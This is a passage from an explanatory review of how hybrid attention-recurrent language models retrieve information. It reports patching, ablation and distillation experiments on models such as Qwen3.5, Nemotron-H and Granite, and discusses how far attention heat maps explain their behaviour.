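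Bick and colleagues found the same two roles in recurrent models, again concentrated in a few heads. These models had smoother patterns of implicit attention and needed more heads to perform the roles. In hybrids, the attention layers took over the aggregating. When the researchers replaced one of the important heads in a trained recurrent model with an attention head, the model's MMLU score improved more than when they put the attention head anywhere else.

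An aggregate head's heat map shows attention to a line break, which can be interpreted only by knowing what earlier layers stored there. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues solved a similar problem by searching for the head that had moved information about Zambia to the word "a". If a recurrent layer moves the information instead, no such head exists. The aggregate head's pattern still shows which line break it read, but researchers need another method to find out how the content got there.

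### How few heads a hybrid needs

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, used these findings to build hybrids with very little attention. They disabled each of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B in turn and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in a list. They kept the most important heads, replaced the rest with recurrent ones, and trained the hybrid to imitate the original model. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the original model's.

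| Attention heads kept | Retrieval-heavy tasks | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2 | 101.4 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 101.3 |
| 20 | 95.8 | 101.9 |
| 512 | 98.2 | 103.0 |

Ten attention heads recovered nearly everything the purely recurrent version had lost. Someone studying such a model would have ten heat maps per text instead of 512, most of them from heads that matter for retrieval. But those heads were chosen without using attention patterns, so this result is stronger evidence of where retrieval happens than of how well heat maps reveal it.

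The recurrent heads also mattered for retrieval. In the hybrid with 20 attention heads, disabling any one of 11 attention heads or 5 of the 492 recurrent heads reduced accuracy on the lookup task to under 70%. Shrinking the recurrent state from size 64 to 8 lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 90.0%, and shrinking it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6%. Bick and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and their lookup task may miss heads that other kinds of retrieval need.

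### Recurrent layers that build the query

The experiments above show that hybrids need attention to retrieve, but not that attention is sufficient. Zeng and colleagues used a dictionary task with entries such as "mango=wood". Removing only the first recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less in every model where they tried it, even though all the attention layers were intact. In Qwen3.5-9B, a linear transformation of each token could replace the whole first block of recurrent layers without reducing accuracy on this task. That block therefore seems to prepare the tokens for the lookup without needing to move information between them.

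To locate a later recurrent block with a more specific role, Zeng and colleagues first cut the network off after each layer in turn. Retrieval appeared suddenly when they included layer 19, an attention layer they call the *reader*. The block is the three recurrent layers just before the reader, which they removed in one experiment and patched in another.

Removing the block drew the reader's attention away from the correct entry, but two later attention layers still found the answer, because the recurrent blocks between them carry a weaker signal about which key the question asks for. This resembles how backup heads compensate in GPT-2. Smaller models had less backup, and removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in the 1-billion-parameter Granite model.

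Patching the block's output at the last token redirected the answer in 97–99% of pairs, depending on the wording of the dictionary and question. Patching any other block, or this block at the positions of the dictionary entries, had no effect.

The recurrent block mainly shapes the reader's query, rather than the keys the query is compared with. Zeng and colleagues tested this by recomputing the reader's attention from a mixture of two runs, one with the block and one without it. They measured selectivity, the logarithm of the attention on the correct entry minus the average logarithm for the other entries. Selectivity was 5.45 in the normal model. With keys from the run without the block, it was still 4.80, and the correct entry always received the most attention. With the query from that run, it fell to 1.36, and the correct entry received the most attention in only about half of the prompts.

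The block's recurrent state contained the information about what to look up. Copying the state just before the last token redirected 99% of answers, while replacing what the block received at the last token redirected none. In a transformer, a head might fetch this information by attending to the word "mango" in the question, which would be visible in its heat map. In Qwen3.5, the heat map shows the reader attending to "mango=wood" but not the earlier step that directed its attention there.

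In the 7-billion-parameter Granite model, attention can also move without changing the answer. The model has two readers, each with its own recurrent block before it. Moving the first block's output between prompts shifted 0.80 of the first reader's attention to the other entry, but changed the answer in only 3–6% of pairs, because the second reader still used the original query. A researcher who saw only the first reader's heat map would therefore have predicted the wrong answer for almost every pair. Moving both blocks' outputs changed at least 90% of answers.

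Larger models seem to spread the work of finding the answer across more blocks. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single block could redirect the answer, but moving several together redirected 98% of answers. Removing those blocks left accuracy at 100%. As more blocks can find the answer independently, one block's attention pattern becomes weaker evidence about what the model's output depends on.

### A question that needs two lookups

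*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studied questions whose answer depends on a name that the question doesn't mention. Suppose a prompt states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. To answer "Where is the ball?", the model must first find "Alice", then use that name as the key for a second lookup.

The researchers wanted to know what the vector at the last token contains as it passes through the layers. They built pairs of prompts in which different possibilities would lead to different answers:

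- In the first prompt, the ball belongs to Alice, and the 14th fact puts her in the office.
- The second prompt asks about a pen. In its list of facts, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen, and Carol is in the hall. Bob's location is the 14th fact.

They copied the last token's vector from the first prompt into the second at the same layer and let the model continue. If the vector already held the answer, the score of "office" should rise. If it held "Alice" as a key, "garden" should rise, because Alice is in the garden in the second prompt. If it held only the position of the fact, "kitchen" should rise. None of these possibilities would raise the score of "hall", so it served as the baseline.

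The main version of the test used arbitrary three-letter keys and two-digit numbers rather than names and places. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid with 8 billion parameters, the key's effect grew up to the input of the last attention layer. After that layer the effect disappeared, and copying the vector promoted the first prompt's answer instead.

To measure where the answer formed, let αₗ be how much more "office" gains than "hall" when the researchers copy the vector at the input of layer l. The contribution of layer l is then

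Δₗ = αₗ₊₁ − αₗ

The attention layers accounted for 95% of the positive contributions in Nemotron-H, although they are only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens. In a version of the test with people, objects and places, their share was 86%.

Those percentages cover only how the answer forms at the last token. Recurrent layers had helped deliver the key. Replacing the outputs of three recurrent layers with outputs from a run about Bob reduced the lookup of Alice to about 10% of its normal strength. Doing the same to three comparison layers left it at 72%.

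The second lookup in Nemotron-H was concentrated in a few heads of the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues used activation patching to choose eight of the layer's 32 heads, and these reproduced nearly all of the key's effect, more than any random set of eight they tried. Heat maps of the eight could show which fact each head attended to, but not how the model had connected the ball to Alice.

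### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Nemotron-H has five recurrent layers after its last attention layer. Kale and colleagues tested whether these layers can look up a fact in their own memory. They again asked where the ball was, with Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen. They also prepared two prompts with a question about Carol's cup instead. Alice and Bob were in the same places in one prompt and had swapped places in the other. At the last token of the question about the ball, they replaced the five layers' recurrent states with those from one of these prompts, then with those from the other.

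Everything else came from the original prompt, so any difference between the two runs came from the memory of where Alice and Bob were. Exchanging their locations made the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" 2.7 times as high, and 1.3 to 1.7 times as high in three other hybrids. Exchanging two locations that the question didn't depend on changed Nemotron-H's odds by a factor of only 1.06. Another version of the test separated Alice's name from the position of her fact in the list, and the answer depended mostly on the name, not the position.

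The effect was usually too small to change the answer. If attention has made "garden" 20 times as likely as "kitchen", a shift toward "kitchen" by a factor of 2.7 still leaves "garden" about 7 times as likely. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the memory's location replaced the original answer 22 percentage points more often in Nemotron-H and 1.4 to 11 points more often in the other three models.

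This lookup cannot appear in any attention pattern, because no attention layer follows. Kale and colleagues write the recurrent layer's output as the same kind of weighted sum that defines implicit attention, so researchers could in principle draw a substitute map for these layers. However, Kale and colleagues established the lookup by replacing the memory rather than by reading such a map.

It is also hard to predict which models do this. Three of the seven hybrids tested showed no sign of it, including a larger Nemotron-H. One model that showed the effect had been distilled from a model that didn't. The smaller Nemotron-H showed it when the answers were places, but not when they were two-digit numbers.

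These results partly conflict with Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention. The two studies agree on RecurrentGemma, which was one of the three models without the effect. Its recurrent layers update each number in the state separately, so a query has nothing to match against. In other hybrids, a test that scores only the words a model writes could easily miss a modest change in the odds.

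### Instructions and ordinary questions

In dictionary, needle-in-a-haystack and generated fact-list tests, a model can copy the answer from one place. Attention patterns have been most reliable under those conditions, so these tests probably overstate how much of a hybrid's behaviour the patterns account for.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, compared retrieval with instruction following in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let each model process a text, then kept either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items with only the keys and values, but got none right with only the recurrent state. For an instruction to answer in a particular language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70–80% of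 the models' accuracy, while the keys and values alone led to the right language only about 1% of the time.

Erasing one kind of memory puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which could explain some of these failures. In a second experiment, Afendulev and colleagues avoided this by combining the attention memory from one text with the recurrent state from another. Each text had its own dictionary and language instruction. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first text in the language specified in the second.

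The model could still retrieve the instruction through its attention layers. After "Answer only in French", a model with only the attention memory correctly named French when asked which language to use, but replied to "Hello, how are you?" in English. A heat map with a large weight on "French" would therefore be poor evidence that this attention determined the answer's language.

Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, used more natural questions, from six datasets whose texts averaged 84,000 tokens. They let information pass from the text to the question through only one kind of layer at a time. Qwen3.5-4B normally answered 30.2% of questions correctly. It scored 20.2% when only attention could carry the information and 5.1% when only the recurrent layers could. Attention mattered most, but about a third of the model's accuracy depended on the recurrent layers.

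Attention alone preserved 63% of the model's accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the text and 46% when it didn't. It preserved 60% for questions that needed one piece of evidence and 50% for those that needed several. Blocking a route creates an unusual condition here too, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the direction of the differences fits the other experiments. In a hybrid, attention patterns are good evidence of where the model found a fact it could copy, and weaker evidence when it had to infer an answer or combine information from several places.

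Developers can also change how much a hybrid relies on each type of layer. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on question answering raised the attention-only score from 20.2% to 25.0% and left the recurrent-only score at about 5%. They then added a training objective that blocked attention to the earlier text, so the model had to use its recurrent state. This raised average accuracy by a further 3.9 percentage points. Hybrids trained this way would perform better, but more of the information they use would pass through layers that have no attention patterns.
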